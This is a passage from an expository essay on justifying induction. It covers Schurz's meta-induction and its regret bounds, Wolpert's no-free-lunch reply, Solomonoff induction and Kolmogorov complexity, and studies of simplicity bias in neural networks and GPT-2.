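The solution is to predict a weighted average of the methods' predictions. Computer scientists developed this approach under the name "prediction with expert advice". A method with a total loss of L so far has the weight exp(−ηL), where η is a positive number that determines how quickly the weights respond to success. Schurz defines the weights by regret instead, but the average is the same because the meta-inductivist's own loss scales every weight by the same factor.

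These examples use the same pool of two, with η = 0.0745, a value suited to 1,000 rounds. If eight of the first ten mornings are tasty, "always tasty" leads by six, its weight is about 1.56 times its rival's, and the meta-inductivist predicts 0.61. If 80 of the first 100 are tasty, the lead is 60 and the prediction is 0.99. On the alternating mornings the lead is never more than one, so the prediction stays between 0.48 and 0.5. After 1,000 alternating mornings, the meta-inductivist's total loss, measured by distance, is about 509, compared with 500 for each method in the pool and 1,000 for someone who imitates the best method so far.

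The general result requires that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the loss function is *convex* in the prediction, which means that an average of several predictions never has a greater loss than the average of their losses. Distance and squared distance are both convex. For a pool of K methods and n rounds, the meta-inductivist's average regret is then at most

√(ln K/(2n)).

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.034.

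The proof follows the total weight W of the pool. At the start every method has a weight of 1, so W = K. In a round where method i has a loss of ℓᵢ, its weight shrinks by the factor exp(−ηℓᵢ). If pᵢ is method i's share of the total weight before the round, W shrinks by the factor Σ pᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ). Hoeffding's inequality, which also supplied the bound for empirical risk minimisation, puts a limit on this factor:

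Σ pᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ) ≤ exp(−η Σ pᵢℓᵢ + η²/8).

By convexity, the meta-inductivist's own loss in the round is at most Σ pᵢℓᵢ, so the inequality still holds with that loss in place of the sum. Whenever the meta-inductivist loses heavily, then, the pool's total weight must fall sharply. After n rounds in which the meta-inductivist has lost L in total,

W ≤ K exp(−ηL + η²n/8).

But W cannot be smaller than the weight of the best method alone, which is exp(−ηL*) if that method has lost L* in total. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

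L − L* ≤ ln K/η + ηn/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln K/n), where it equals √(n ln K/2). Dividing by n gives the bound.

This is the same expression as the bound for empirical risk minimisation, with methods in place of hypotheses. That bound assumed independent draws from one source, but this one holds even if the mill changes its oats every morning or an enemy chooses each bowl to make the meta-inductivist's predictions wrong. It limits the meta-inductivist's error only relative to the methods in the pool, so if all ten are wrong 90 per cent of the time, the meta-inductivist may be too.

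The best value of η depends on the number of rounds, which may be unknown in advance. Schurz's preferred version therefore recalculates η as the record grows. Schurz and Thorn (2017), in *A Priori Advantages of Meta-Induction and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, state its bound as 1.77 · √(ln m/n) for m methods, or about 0.085 in the example. They also consider a simpler rule, which weights each method by how far it has outperformed the meta-inductivist and ignores any method that has done worse. Its bound is √(m/n), or 0.1 in the example. For 1,000 methods and 1,000 rounds, the simpler rule's bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, while the other bound is about 0.15.

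All these bounds shrink to zero as the game continues, so both versions are optimal in the long run. Long-run optimality therefore does not select a single method, and Reichenbach's difficulty with rival rules returns in a milder form. Schurz can reply that these rivals, unlike Reichenbach's, also have short-run guarantees, which we can compare.

Someone who has to say "tasty" or "bad" cannot predict an average. One remedy is to choose at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, but this fails if the outcomes can depend on the choice. Schurz proposes a group of meta-inductivists who divide their predictions. If the weighted average is 0.7, seven out of ten say "tasty" and three say "bad", and their average loss equals that of someone who predicted 0.7.

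### Free lunches in the long run

Meta-induction seems to contradict the no-free-lunch theorems because it can *dominate* another method, meaning that in the long run it never does worse and sometimes does better. Schurz and Thorn show that their meta-inductivist dominates every non-clairvoyant method that looks only at past outcomes and not at other methods' records.

Their proof uses an opponent like Putnam's. For any such method, there is a sequence in which each outcome goes against the method's prediction, so the method is right at most half the time. If the pool also includes a forecaster who predicts exactly this sequence, that forecaster is always right, and the meta-inductivist's success rate approaches 100 per cent. The original method cannot make up for this on any other sequence, because it is in the pool too, and the meta-inductivist never falls behind it in the long run.

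Yet with a fixed pool of algorithms, meta-induction is itself a rule that turns past outcomes into predictions, so the weak theorem applies to it. Under the state-uniform prior and with loss measured by distance, its expected success is one half, the same as the methods it dominates. Schurz resolves the conflict by pointing out that this prior gives probability zero to the set of worlds in which meta-induction does better in the long run, so its advantage in those worlds does not raise its expected success.

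Schurz and Thorn object to a prior that gives these worlds zero probability, because there are uncountably many of them and they are the ones in which an intelligent method has a chance of beating guesswork. They conclude that an acceptable prior must give them some positive probability, however small. The number of these worlds is a poor argument for this, since an uncountable set can still be very improbable. The better argument is that someone with no evidence should not be certain that every method will fail. But the requirement of positive probability is a condition on priors, and the regret bound does not depend on any prior.

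The proof of dominance also applies to a perfect forecaster only if that forecaster is in the pool of accessible methods. If the pool stays fixed, Putnam's opponent can defeat the meta-inductivist as easily as anyone else, and some method outside the pool will predict every outcome correctly. Schurz can claim to escape the results against a universal learner only because he compares meta-induction with accessible methods.

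### Three mornings and twenty rounds

In the short run, no history has probability zero, and meta-induction's advantages come with some regret. The next table illustrates this over three mornings. The pool again contains "always tasty" (T) and "always bad" (N), and a method's weight halves with each mistake. The numbers are total losses, measured by distance.

| History | Better of the two methods | Always T | Always 0.5 | Weighted average |
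|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| TNT | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| NTT | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| NTN | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| NNT | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The last three columns have the same total, as the weak theorem requires, so these methods also have the same average regret relative to the better of the two constant methods. (The first column is not a method, because nobody knows in advance which of the two will do better.) But the greatest regret is 3 for "always T", 1.5 for "always 0.5" and only 1.03 for the weighted average.

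Schurz and Thorn ran the same kind of comparison by computer on all 1,048,576 binary sequences of twenty rounds. Their pool contained majority induction (which predicted 0.5 in a tie), its opposite, and a cautious method that always predicted 0.5. One meta-inductivist imitated the best method in this pool, and another used the simpler rule of weighting the methods by regret. A prediction's score was one minus its distance from the outcome, so the highest possible total was 20 and every method averaged 10 across all the sequences. The table groups their results into broader ranges and gives the percentage of sequences in each.

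| Total score | Majority induction | Its opposite | Always 0.5 | Imitate the best | Weighting by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 0 | 13.2 | 0 |
| 8 to just under 10 | 34.0 | 28.5 | 0 | 31.2 | 60.0 |
| Exactly 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 100 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Above 10, up to 13 | 36.6 | 43.5 | 0 | 40.0 | 34.2 |
| Above 13 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Weighting by regret never scored below 8, whereas the opposite of majority induction scored below 1 on two sequences. Weighting by regret also did nearly as well as majority induction on the most regular sequences. Schurz and Thorn say this achieves "the best of both worlds", since the meta-inductivist has high success where success is possible and avoids heavy losses elsewhere. But the meta-inductivist does slightly worse than chance on 60 per cent of all sequences.

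They then sorted the sequences by their share of 1s. The next table gives the average scores. The results are symmetrical, so the scores for a 10 per cent share also apply to a 90 per cent share.

| Share of 1s | Majority induction | Its opposite | Imitate the best | Weighting by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 per cent | 17.50 | 2.50 | 17.12 | 17.14 |
| 10 to 20 per cent | 15.49 | 4.51 | 14.73 | 14.71 |
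| 20 to 30 per cent | 13.43 | 6.57 | 12.23 | 12.12 |
| 30 to 40 per cent | 11.23 | 8.77 | 9.82 | 9.90 |
| 40 to 50 per cent | 8.83 | 11.17 | 9.81 | 9.77 |
| Average under the frequency-uniform prior | 13.30 | 6.70 | 12.74 | 12.73 |

Between 30 and 40 per cent, weighting by regret does worse on average than both majority induction and always predicting 0.5, so twenty rounds are too few for it to combine their strengths everywhere. The last row is also awkward for Schurz. An eater who holds the frequency-uniform prior should use majority induction directly, because meta-induction would only increase the expected loss. Under the state-uniform prior, all the methods tie.

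Schurz and Thorn nevertheless claim that the short-run advantages justify meta-induction even under the state-uniform prior. This goes too far, because someone who holds that prior and measures loss by distance has no reason to care whether losses come in small or large amounts. The expected total is the same. Someone who minds large losses more should use a loss function such as squared distance, but under the state-uniform prior such a function favours predicting 0.5 every time.

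### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert does not dispute the regret bounds. He translates the prediction game into his own framework and finds that every way of combining the pool's predictions has an expected loss of one half when averaged over all targets. He calls the advantages of meta-induction head-to-head distinctions between methods. In his view, such distinctions give no reason to prefer one method to another under the most conventional forms of Bayesian decision theory. He therefore concludes that Schurz's claim to have solved Hume's problem rests on "subtle and rich but ultimately flawed reasoning".

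The point about decision theory follows because a Bayesian calculates each method's expected loss separately and chooses the method with the lowest. Neither expectation depends on whether the methods do badly in the same histories or in different ones. Under equal weights, the Bayesian is therefore indifferent between "always T" and the weighted average, despite the large difference in their worst regrets.

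Schurz replies that the notion of a head-to-head distinction is close to his own account of the short run, in which meta-induction keeps worst-case regret low and still does very well in regular environments. So the two agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether low worst-case regret is a reason to use a method.

For someone who has a prior and trusts it, Wolpert is right. But Hume's sceptic holds that no prior is justified, and someone who accepts this cannot calculate a meaningful expected loss. Such a person needs a rule for choosing without probabilities. Minimising the greatest regret is one such rule, but minimising the greatest loss is another. Someone who followed the second rule over three mornings would always predict 0.5, which never loses more than 1.5, and would learn nothing from any number of bowls. Schurz's answer to Hume therefore needs the further premise that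 it is rational to care about falling behind other methods, and the regret bound cannot establish that premise.

Wolpert also doubts that the guarantees matter much to science. Scientists don't revise their theories after every observation, and at any time they compare only a few, because keeping many theories up to date would take too many resources. Slow revision weakens the guarantee. If the meta-inductivist changes the weights only once every 100 rounds, each block of 100 counts as a single round in the proof. With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound rises from 0.034 to 0.34, which is nearly useless. Comparing fewer theories lowers the bound on regret, but doing almost as well as the best of three theories is a small achievement if all three are poor.

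Wolpert also argues that any meta-inductive method has an anti-inductive counterpart, such as anti-cross-validation, which succeeds under some priors where the original fails. Schurz agrees, but answers that this comparison assumes that the meta-inductivist cannot see the counterpart's predictions. If those predictions are accessible, the counterpart can join the pool of methods, and the meta-inductivist's success will approach the counterpart's wherever the counterpart does best. This works only if the counterpart's predictions come first, so a rival that predicts the opposite of whatever the meta-inductivist has just predicted can never be in the pool.

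### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

Justifying meta-induction does not by itself justify expecting the next loaf of bread to be nourishing, so Schurz adds a second step. Inductive methods have so far predicted better than guessing, clairvoyance and the other non-inductive alternatives. Meta-induction favours methods with good records, so it now favours inductive ones. Schurz thinks this use of past success avoids Hume's circle, because the case for meta-induction rests on a theorem rather than on its own past success. A counter-inductivist would need a similar theorem to make the same argument.

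Sterkenburg examines this step in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* and concludes that the argument "goes a long way", but with qualifications. One is that it needs a very strong empirical premise about the success of science. The exponential weights show why a small lead is not enough. Suppose the pool contains science and nine rivals with equal scores, with η set for 1,000 rounds. If science leads each rival by 10 points at the end, it has only about 30 per cent of the total weight, and the rivals together can override its prediction. With a lead of 50 points, it has 99 per cent. The premise therefore has to be that science has outperformed its rivals by enough to make the meta-inductivist's predictions nearly the same as those of science.

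Sterkenburg's other qualification is that the argument can justify following science only "for now". If inductive methods began to fail tomorrow, the meta-inductivist would gradually abandon them. The guarantee applies to the policy of watching all the methods, not to object-induction. Schurz has since tried to extend the approach from single predictions to general laws.

It is doubtful that the argument justifies object-induction even for one morning. Suppose a neighbour who reads tea leaves happens to make the same prediction as the meta-inductivist today. That agreement gives nobody a reason to trust tea leaves. Science, unlike the tea leaves, agrees with the meta-inductivist because it has a long record of success, but that record counts in its favour only through meta-induction. Schurz may not need to justify object-induction as a method. If the meta-inductivist's prediction is justified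 and science makes the same prediction, someone about to eat has a reason to act on it this morning.

A good reason to act on a prediction is also not always a reason to believe it. Reichenbach's doctor has a good reason to operate but no reason to tell the family that the patient will live. Similarly, the theorem gives the meta-inductivist no reason to think that any method in the pool will succeed tomorrow. Taken literally, the principle about reliability that Schurz adopted from Roger White counts against meta-induction too, so Schurz has to hold that optimality can replace reliability.

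Goodman's riddle creates a further difficulty for the appeal to the record. Suppose the pool contains "always tasty" and a second method that predicts "tasty" for the first 1,000 mornings and "bad" from then on. If the first 1,000 mornings are tasty, both methods have perfect records and equal weights, so the meta-inductivist predicts 0.5 for the next bowl. The regret bound still holds, because the weight will soon shift to whichever method turns out to be right. But the record alone does not favour ordinary induction over such a rival unless the rival was never in the pool or started with a lower weight.

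### The pool of methods

The guarantee covers a finite pool of methods, but people keep inventing new ones. Eckhart Arnold and Sterkenburg both objected that the theorem fails if the pool is infinite or grows without limit. Sterkenburg argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that allows for an expanding pool. Otherwise, the meta-inductivist might do as well as any method known at the start but fall ever further behind methods discovered later.

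In *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), Schurz answered by extending the theorem to pools that grow without limit, provided that the number of methods grows less than exponentially with time. The formula for a fixed pool makes this condition plausible. Average regret depends on (ln K)/n, which shrinks to zero if K grows in proportion to n or n². If one new method arrives each morning, there are 1,000 after 1,000 mornings, and the formula gives about 0.06. If the number of methods doubles each morning, K is 2ⁿ and the formula gives 0.59 however long the game lasts.

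This condition is mild for human inventors, since nobody can keep records for a pool that doubles every day. But the excluded case is important, because the number of possible histories also doubles every morning. Suppose the pool has one forecaster for each of the 2ⁿ possible histories of n mornings, and each forecaster sticks to its history whatever happens. One of them will be right every time. But whatever the record so far, half of the forecasters with any given number of mistakes predict "tasty" for the next morning and half predict "bad". The weighted average is therefore always 0.5, and the meta-inductivist learns nothing from the record.

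This is the state-uniform prior in another form, with equal starting weights for forecasters in place of equal probabilities for histories. Meta-induction avoids that result only if the pool leaves out most of the possible forecasters or the forecasters start with unequal weights. The proof of the regret bound allows unequal weights. If a method starts with a share w of the total weight, ln(1/w) replaces ln K in the bound on regret relative to that method, and the pool can be infinite, such as a list of all computer programs that make predictions. The meta-inductivist then has to decide which programs start with more weight before any of them has a track record.

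## Simplicity and universal priors

A common way to weight an infinite list of programs is to give shorter programs more initial weight. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. A preference for simplicity is still an inductive bias, so it must fail in some worlds. Its defenders think it is special because a single bias of this kind can detect every pattern that a computer could produce.

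### The length of the shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A sequence of a million mornings on which good and bad bowls alternate has low complexity, because one line of code prints it. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the list of results.

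Most sequences, like the coin tosses, have no short description. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records of 100 mornings but fewer than 2⁸¹ programs of 80 bits or less, and each program prints at most one record. Fewer than one record in 500,000 therefore has a complexity of 80 bits or less. The state-uniform prior assigns nearly all its probability to sequences with no short description.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive a no-free-lunch theorem from this count. If the labels in a large dataset are drawn uniformly at random, then with high probability no short program fits them much better than chance. This holds even for labels the program has already seen, whereas Wolpert's theorem concerns only new cases. A short program that fit well, together with a list of corrections, would be a short description of the labels, and nearly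 all sets of labels have no short description. With a million yes-or-no labels, a classifier whose program takes 10,000 bits can shorten the description of the labels by only about 1 per cent.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string requires knowing what every shorter program prints, and no general method can tell which of those will run forever. A file compressor gives an upper bound, because the compressed file and the code that unpacks it together form a program that prints the original.

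### A mixture of all programs

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff used programs to define a prior. If each bit of a program is chosen by tossing a fair coin, a given 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, and every extra bit halves the probability. The prior probability of a record is the probability that the output of such a random program begins with that record. This prior is also a weighted mixture of all the forecasts that programs can make. *Solomonoff induction* predicts with this mixture and updates the weights as outcomes come in.

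The prior can break the tie that defeated the meta-inductivist after 1,000 tasty mornings. The program for "tasty for 1,000 mornings, then bad" has to contain the number 1,000, which the program for "always tasty" does not need. In a simple code that Ebtekar and colleagues use for whole numbers, this number takes 19 bits, made up of nine zeros followed by its ten binary digits. The longer rule therefore starts with at most about 1/524,000 of the weight of "always tasty". A forecaster who considers only these two rules gives a probability of more than 0.99999 that the next bowl will be tasty.

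### At most twenty bits behind

The main guarantee for such mixtures uses *log loss*. A forecaster who gave probability p to the actual outcome loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0 if p is 1, 1 if p is 1/2, and 2 if p is 1/4. The losses over a record x add up to log₂(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the product of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the successive outcomes.

Write ξ(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to the whole record. It is the sum of the contributions wᵢνᵢ(x) from all the programs, where wᵢ is a program's starting weight. No contribution is negative, so for any one program with weight w and forecasts ν,

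ξ(x) ≥ w ν(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log₂(1/ξ(x)) − log₂(1/ν(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w).

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret with respect to that program. If the program's starting weight is 2⁻²⁰, the program is never more than 20 bits ahead of the mixture in total, whatever the outcomes and however long the record.

The table illustrates this with a mixture of two forecasters, in a case where every bowl is tasty. One forecaster has almost all the weight and gives each morning's bowl a probability of 1/2 of being tasty. The other has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and gives each bowl a probability of 1.

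| Tasty mornings so far | Coin forecaster's total loss | Mixture's total loss | Mixture's probability for another tasty bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.5005 |
| 20 | 20 | 19.0 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.9995 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.0 | almost 1 |

The mixture incurs nearly all of its 20-bit loss in roughly the first 25 mornings. The meta-inductivist's bound for ordinary distance is much weaker, because it grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After a million rounds, it allows a regret of about 2,600 relative to a rival predictor with the same starting weight.

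### Why the theorems still hold

The bound holds for every history, but it only compares the mixture with the programs in it, just as the meta-inductivist's bound only compares the meta-inductivist with its competitors. It is therefore not the free lunch that the theorems rule out.

Averaged over all histories with equal weights, Solomonoff's mixture does slightly worse than a forecaster who ignores the data and always gives a probability of one half. That forecaster loses exactly one bit every morning, and any other forecast has a higher expected log loss (a forecast of 0.9, for example, loses 1.74 bits on average). The mixture does only slightly worse because this forecaster is one of the programs in it, and a short one.

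A counting argument like those behind the original theorems limits how often the mixture can do well. To be 20 bits ahead of the coin forecaster after n mornings, a forecaster must have given the actual record a probability of at least 2²⁰/2ⁿ. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so no forecaster can be that far ahead on more than 2ⁿ/2²⁰ of the 2ⁿ possible records, or about one in a million. Solomonoff's mixture succeeds mainly on records that short programs can generate, but a different prior could succeed mainly on others.

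The guarantee also disappears if the forecaster has to predict "tasty" or "bad" outright instead of giving a probability, for the same reason that the meta-inductivist had to hedge. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the mixture can then fall further and further behind "always tasty" or "always bad", although both rules have very short programs.

### No computer can run it

Putnam's argument implies that no computable method learns every computable sequence. Solomonoff's approach, which the mathematician Leonid Levin later made rigorous, tries to avoid this result by weakening the computability requirement, but Sterkenburg explains why this fails.

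The weaker condition is that a program can approximate a probability from below. A program can do this for the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives a record by running all programs side by side and adding each one's weight to a total when its output is found to begin with that record. The total can only rise, and it approaches the true value, but nobody can tell at any stage how close it is. Some programs stop after printing a few outcomes, so the probabilities for "tasty" and "bad" may add up to less than one. Unlike the class of computable priors, the class of all priors that meet the weaker condition contains a mixture of all its members.

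However, a forecast is a ratio of two prior probabilities. The probability that the next bowl is tasty is the prior probability of the record followed by "tasty", divided by the prior probability of the record alone. The estimates of both keep rising, so their ratio can rise or fall.

Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate these forecasts from below either. If one could, an opponent could use it to search for a number of tasty bowls after which the forecast for another tasty bowl exceeds one half, and then serve a bad one. The search would succeed because an endless run of tasty bowls is a computable pattern, and the method learns all of those. Since the estimate never falls, it also cannot drop back below one half later. By repeating this forever, the opponent would produce a computable sequence that the method never learns, which contradicts the assumption.

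The forecasts therefore meet only a still weaker condition, that a program's estimates eventually settle on the right value, though they may rise and fall many times first. If we admit all methods that meet this condition as rivals, Putnam's original argument applies to them too, and Sterkenburg adds that weakening the condition further never helps.

The eater needs a forecast by breakfast, so must stop improving the estimates at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary algorithm and Putnam's opponent can defeat it. If no program could determine this, the eater is not following a method that anyone can carry out.

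Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the ideal is uncomputable, but point out that approximations can still compete with programs that are short and fast. One can give each n-bit program a 2⁻ⁿ share of the available computing time, so that a 20-bit program runs about a million times more slowly than it would alone.

### Which programming language

The tie between the two oatmeal rules depended on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol means "tasty for 1,000 mornings, then bad", while "always tasty" takes a long program. Goodman's point about "green" and "grue" applies to programming languages as much as to English.

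Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity answer with the *invariance theorem*. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through a translator, so a sequence's complexities in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator. If that length is 1,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a record of a billion mornings, but for a record of 100 it can determine which sequences count as simple. Sterkenburg observes that if we start with a particular sequence and then choose the languages, its complexities can differ by as much as we like.

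The same freedom makes every prior a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always devise a code that gives the most probable sequences the shortest descriptions. Under the state-uniform prior, for instance, such a code describes every record of ten mornings in ten bits, so all of them are equally simple.

Sterkenburg's deeper objection is that simplicity plays no part in the proof that the method is reliable. The proof needs only that the mixture *dominates* each of its members, ξ(x) ≥ w ν(x), which holds for any positive weights. He also cites a theorem that the priors definable by running random programs on general-purpose machines are exactly those definable by putting computable positive weights on the full list of candidates. The first description makes the prior look like a preference for short programs, but the same prior can be defined without reference to length.

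A defender can reply that the weights affect how soon the method succeeds. If "always tasty" had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻²⁰, the mixture would still learn it, but might take about a thousand mornings. (The weights in an infinite list must shrink towards zero, so some hypotheses will always be learned slowly.) This is a reason to care about the weights, but not a reason to give the large ones to hypotheses that are short in one particular language. Sterkenburg says that any argument for a preferred language would look much like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

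He draws a similar conclusion about the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction as closely as possible. For any algorithm that a computer can run, someone can choose a language and a time limit under which it counts as an approximation. The advice therefore excludes no runnable algorithm, not even one that predicts that past patterns will not continue.

### Information one already has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute notion of simplicity. They propose to replace simplicity with *accessibility*, a term they adapt from Schurz, and to measure how hard it is to reach a piece of information from what a person already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title.

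They use the term *information vantage point* for everything a learner can already consult. Formally, this is a general-purpose computer with access to a fixed, possibly infinite store of data q, which might hold a snapshot of the web. Solomonoff induction from this vantage point gives more weight to programs that are short when they can look things up in q. The choice of language then matters less, because q can contain translators for every language the learner knows.

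This also partly answers the puzzle of the two classes of 361 functions. After seeing only that 4 goes to 4, a learner with ordinary mathematics in its store can name the function that leaves every number unchanged. The rival cubic has no short description for this learner until it has the other two observations. An observer who had always recorded the transformed labels would have a different store and would find the cubic easier to describe.

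Their central theorem concerns a rival forecaster whose program, r, may be as long as one likes. Let M(x | q) be the probability that the mixture gives to the record when it can consult q, and M(x | q, r) the probability when it can consult the rival's program too. The quantity

I = log₂ [M(x | q, r) / M(x | q)]

measures how much additional information about the data the rival's program contains, or how many bits of loss the mixture would have saved by reading it. The theorem says that the rival's lead in log loss is at most I, plus a constant that depends only on the reference computer.

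The proof again uses dominance. A mixture that is given r can run it, so M(x | q, r) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the rival assigned to the record. Dividing both by M(x | q) and taking logarithms gives the result.

Two neighbours who compete against the eater show how the new bound improves on log₂(1/w). One has written the next 100 verdicts into a program, and can be about 100 bits ahead if the verdicts look random to everyone else. The other's program contains a billion random digits. A program that long has a tiny starting weight, so the earlier bound would allow a lead of a billion bits. The new bound allows almost none, because the digits contain no information about the verdicts.

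Another theorem limits what anyone can gain by writing a clever program. If a program of n bits uses q and any number of coin tosses to produce a rival forecaster, the rival contains, on average, at most about n bits of additional information about the data. The probability that it contains 20 bits more than that is less than about one in a million. Generating every possible forecaster does not help. Ebtekar and colleagues compare this to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, where directions to any particular book would generally be as long as the book.

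### Nobody could have done better

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that "we cannot be sure that the world adheres to any structure". They can also prove that Solomonoff induction predicts nearly as well as someone who knows the process generating the data, if that process is computable and has low complexity. But nothing about the learner's vantage point makes the process simple, so they prefer the guarantee about performance relative to rivals. Like Schurz, they argue for optimality rather than reliability.

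Even that argument needs several assumptions. The measure I depends on the actual data, so a neighbour who writes down 20 random guesses that all turn out to be correct has a program with 20 bits of information about those mornings, despite knowing nothing. By itself, the theorem about rivals is therefore close to a restatement of its definitions. The claim that such luck is rare comes from the theorem about coin tosses, which assumes that the tosses are fair and independent of the verdicts. To conclude that no engineer could design a much better forecaster, Ebtekar and colleagues also assume that a computer could carry out every physical process, including the engineer's thinking. These assumptions are plausible, but people's grounds for them are inductive.

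The comparison is also uneven, because forecasters that nobody could use do not count as serious rivals, yet nobody can use the forecaster with the guarantee either. Schurz's meta-inductivist has a more modest guarantee but can actually make predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues present their result as an ideal for a learner with unlimited computing power, and it supports a real algorithm only to the extent that the algorithm comes close to that ideal.

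One of their own examples shows how little the guarantee implies about tomorrow. Suppose an eater has used Solomonoff induction since the first breakfast, and every bowl has been tasty. As the run gets longer, the probability the eater assigns to a bad bowl tomorrow approaches zero, because the eater has to predict almost as well as "always tasty" over the whole record. Now suppose the eater treats the same run as background information and starts counting losses tomorrow. The probability of a bad bowl tomorrow then never falls below a fixed positive level, however long the run, because "tomorrow's bowl will be bad" is a short program given that background, and the eater must hedge against it.

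Both eaters satisfy the theorem, but their losses are counted from different starting dates, so the guarantee alone does not determine how strongly a given run of tasty mornings should count. Hume asked what reason the first eater has to expect another tasty bowl. The theorem guarantees that no accessible forecaster could have done much better over the whole record, which may be a reason to adopt the policy but is not evidence about the oatmeal.

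### Simplicity in data and in networks

If regularities with short programs are common in the real world, a preference for simplicity will often succeed whether or not anyone can justify it in advance. Goldblum and colleagues argued for this in a 2024 position paper. They compressed a set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a set of speech recordings to 8.36 gigabytes, including the code that unpacks the files. After shuffling the contents at random, they could compress them only to 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. The order of the text therefore reduced the compressed size by more than half, and the order of the audio reduced it by about 14 per cent. If the datasets had come from a uniform distribution, the probability of compressing the reviews this much would have been less than one in 10 to the power of a billion.

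They then looked for the same preference in neural networks. One experiment applied networks designed for images to tables of data unrelated to images, such as records of flight delays, by turning each column into a pixel. The networks still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Error bounds that depend only on how well a network fits the data and how far it can be compressed nearly matched the measured errors.

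In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on sequences of 100 binary symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, and drew 100,000 sequences from each source.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 with random weights, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
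| Trained GPT-2, base size | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

They stress that even untrained models prefer simple sequences. With so many samples, the difference is certainly not due to chance, but it is tiny, about 0.4 on a scale of 100. Nearly all of the preference in this test came from training on human text, so the test is much better evidence of repetition in text than of a strong preference for simplicity in untrained networks. In a related test, GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, but it too had been trained on a vast amount of text.

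Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses simplicity to explain why networks with millions of weights predict well from far fewer observations than the bound for empirical risk minimisation requires. That bound counts all the hypotheses a network could represent. Wilson uses one that depends on the prior probability P(h) of the hypothesis the network ends up with. With probability at least 1 − δ,

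risk ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Any prior works, as long as it is fixed before the data are seen. Suppose a network's prior probability halves with each extra bit of its compressed file size. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, a trained network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a risk at most about 8 percentage points above its training error after 50,000 observations. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this kind to prove that a network with millions of weights was wrong on at most 16.6 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes, where random guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time.

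The bound assumes that the data are independent draws from one source, not that the world is simple. Anyone can then check whether the network both fits the data and compresses. A large network can still fit random labels perfectly, but it will not compress, and the bound becomes useless. Whether a network does both depends on the data, so the bound can explain a success after the fact but cannot guarantee one in advance.

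Wilson uses the term *soft inductive bias* for a preference that rules nothing out. Goldblum and colleagues tried one by combining a small image network with a large one and penalising reliance on the large one. The combination got 93.9 per cent right on CIFAR-10, where the small network is better, and 81.1 per cent on the much larger ImageNet dataset, where the large network is better. Both times it matched the better network. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than the small network alone, with 72.0 per cent against 75.2 per cent.

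### Where a network's preference comes from

It is less clear how an ordinary network comes to prefer simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald attribute part of this preference to the usual training method. Wilson thinks this method plays only a minor role, and cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data. These networks predicted new cases about as well as trained ones. According to the *volume hypothesis*, this is because good solutions take up more of the space of possible weights.

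*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the original experiments used very simple tasks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) study matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. They prove that when weights are drawn at random from those that fit the data, predictions on new cases get worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. The volume hypothesis therefore cannot be right for networks of every shape.

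Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that compute yes-or-no functions. They drew the weights at random and found that functions with longer compressed descriptions were exponentially rarer, a pattern they likened to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting, but sees no use in treating one popular compression method as a substitute for a universal standard of simplicity. He thinks the experiment identifies a particular inductive bias, and that researchers still have to find out which data it suits.

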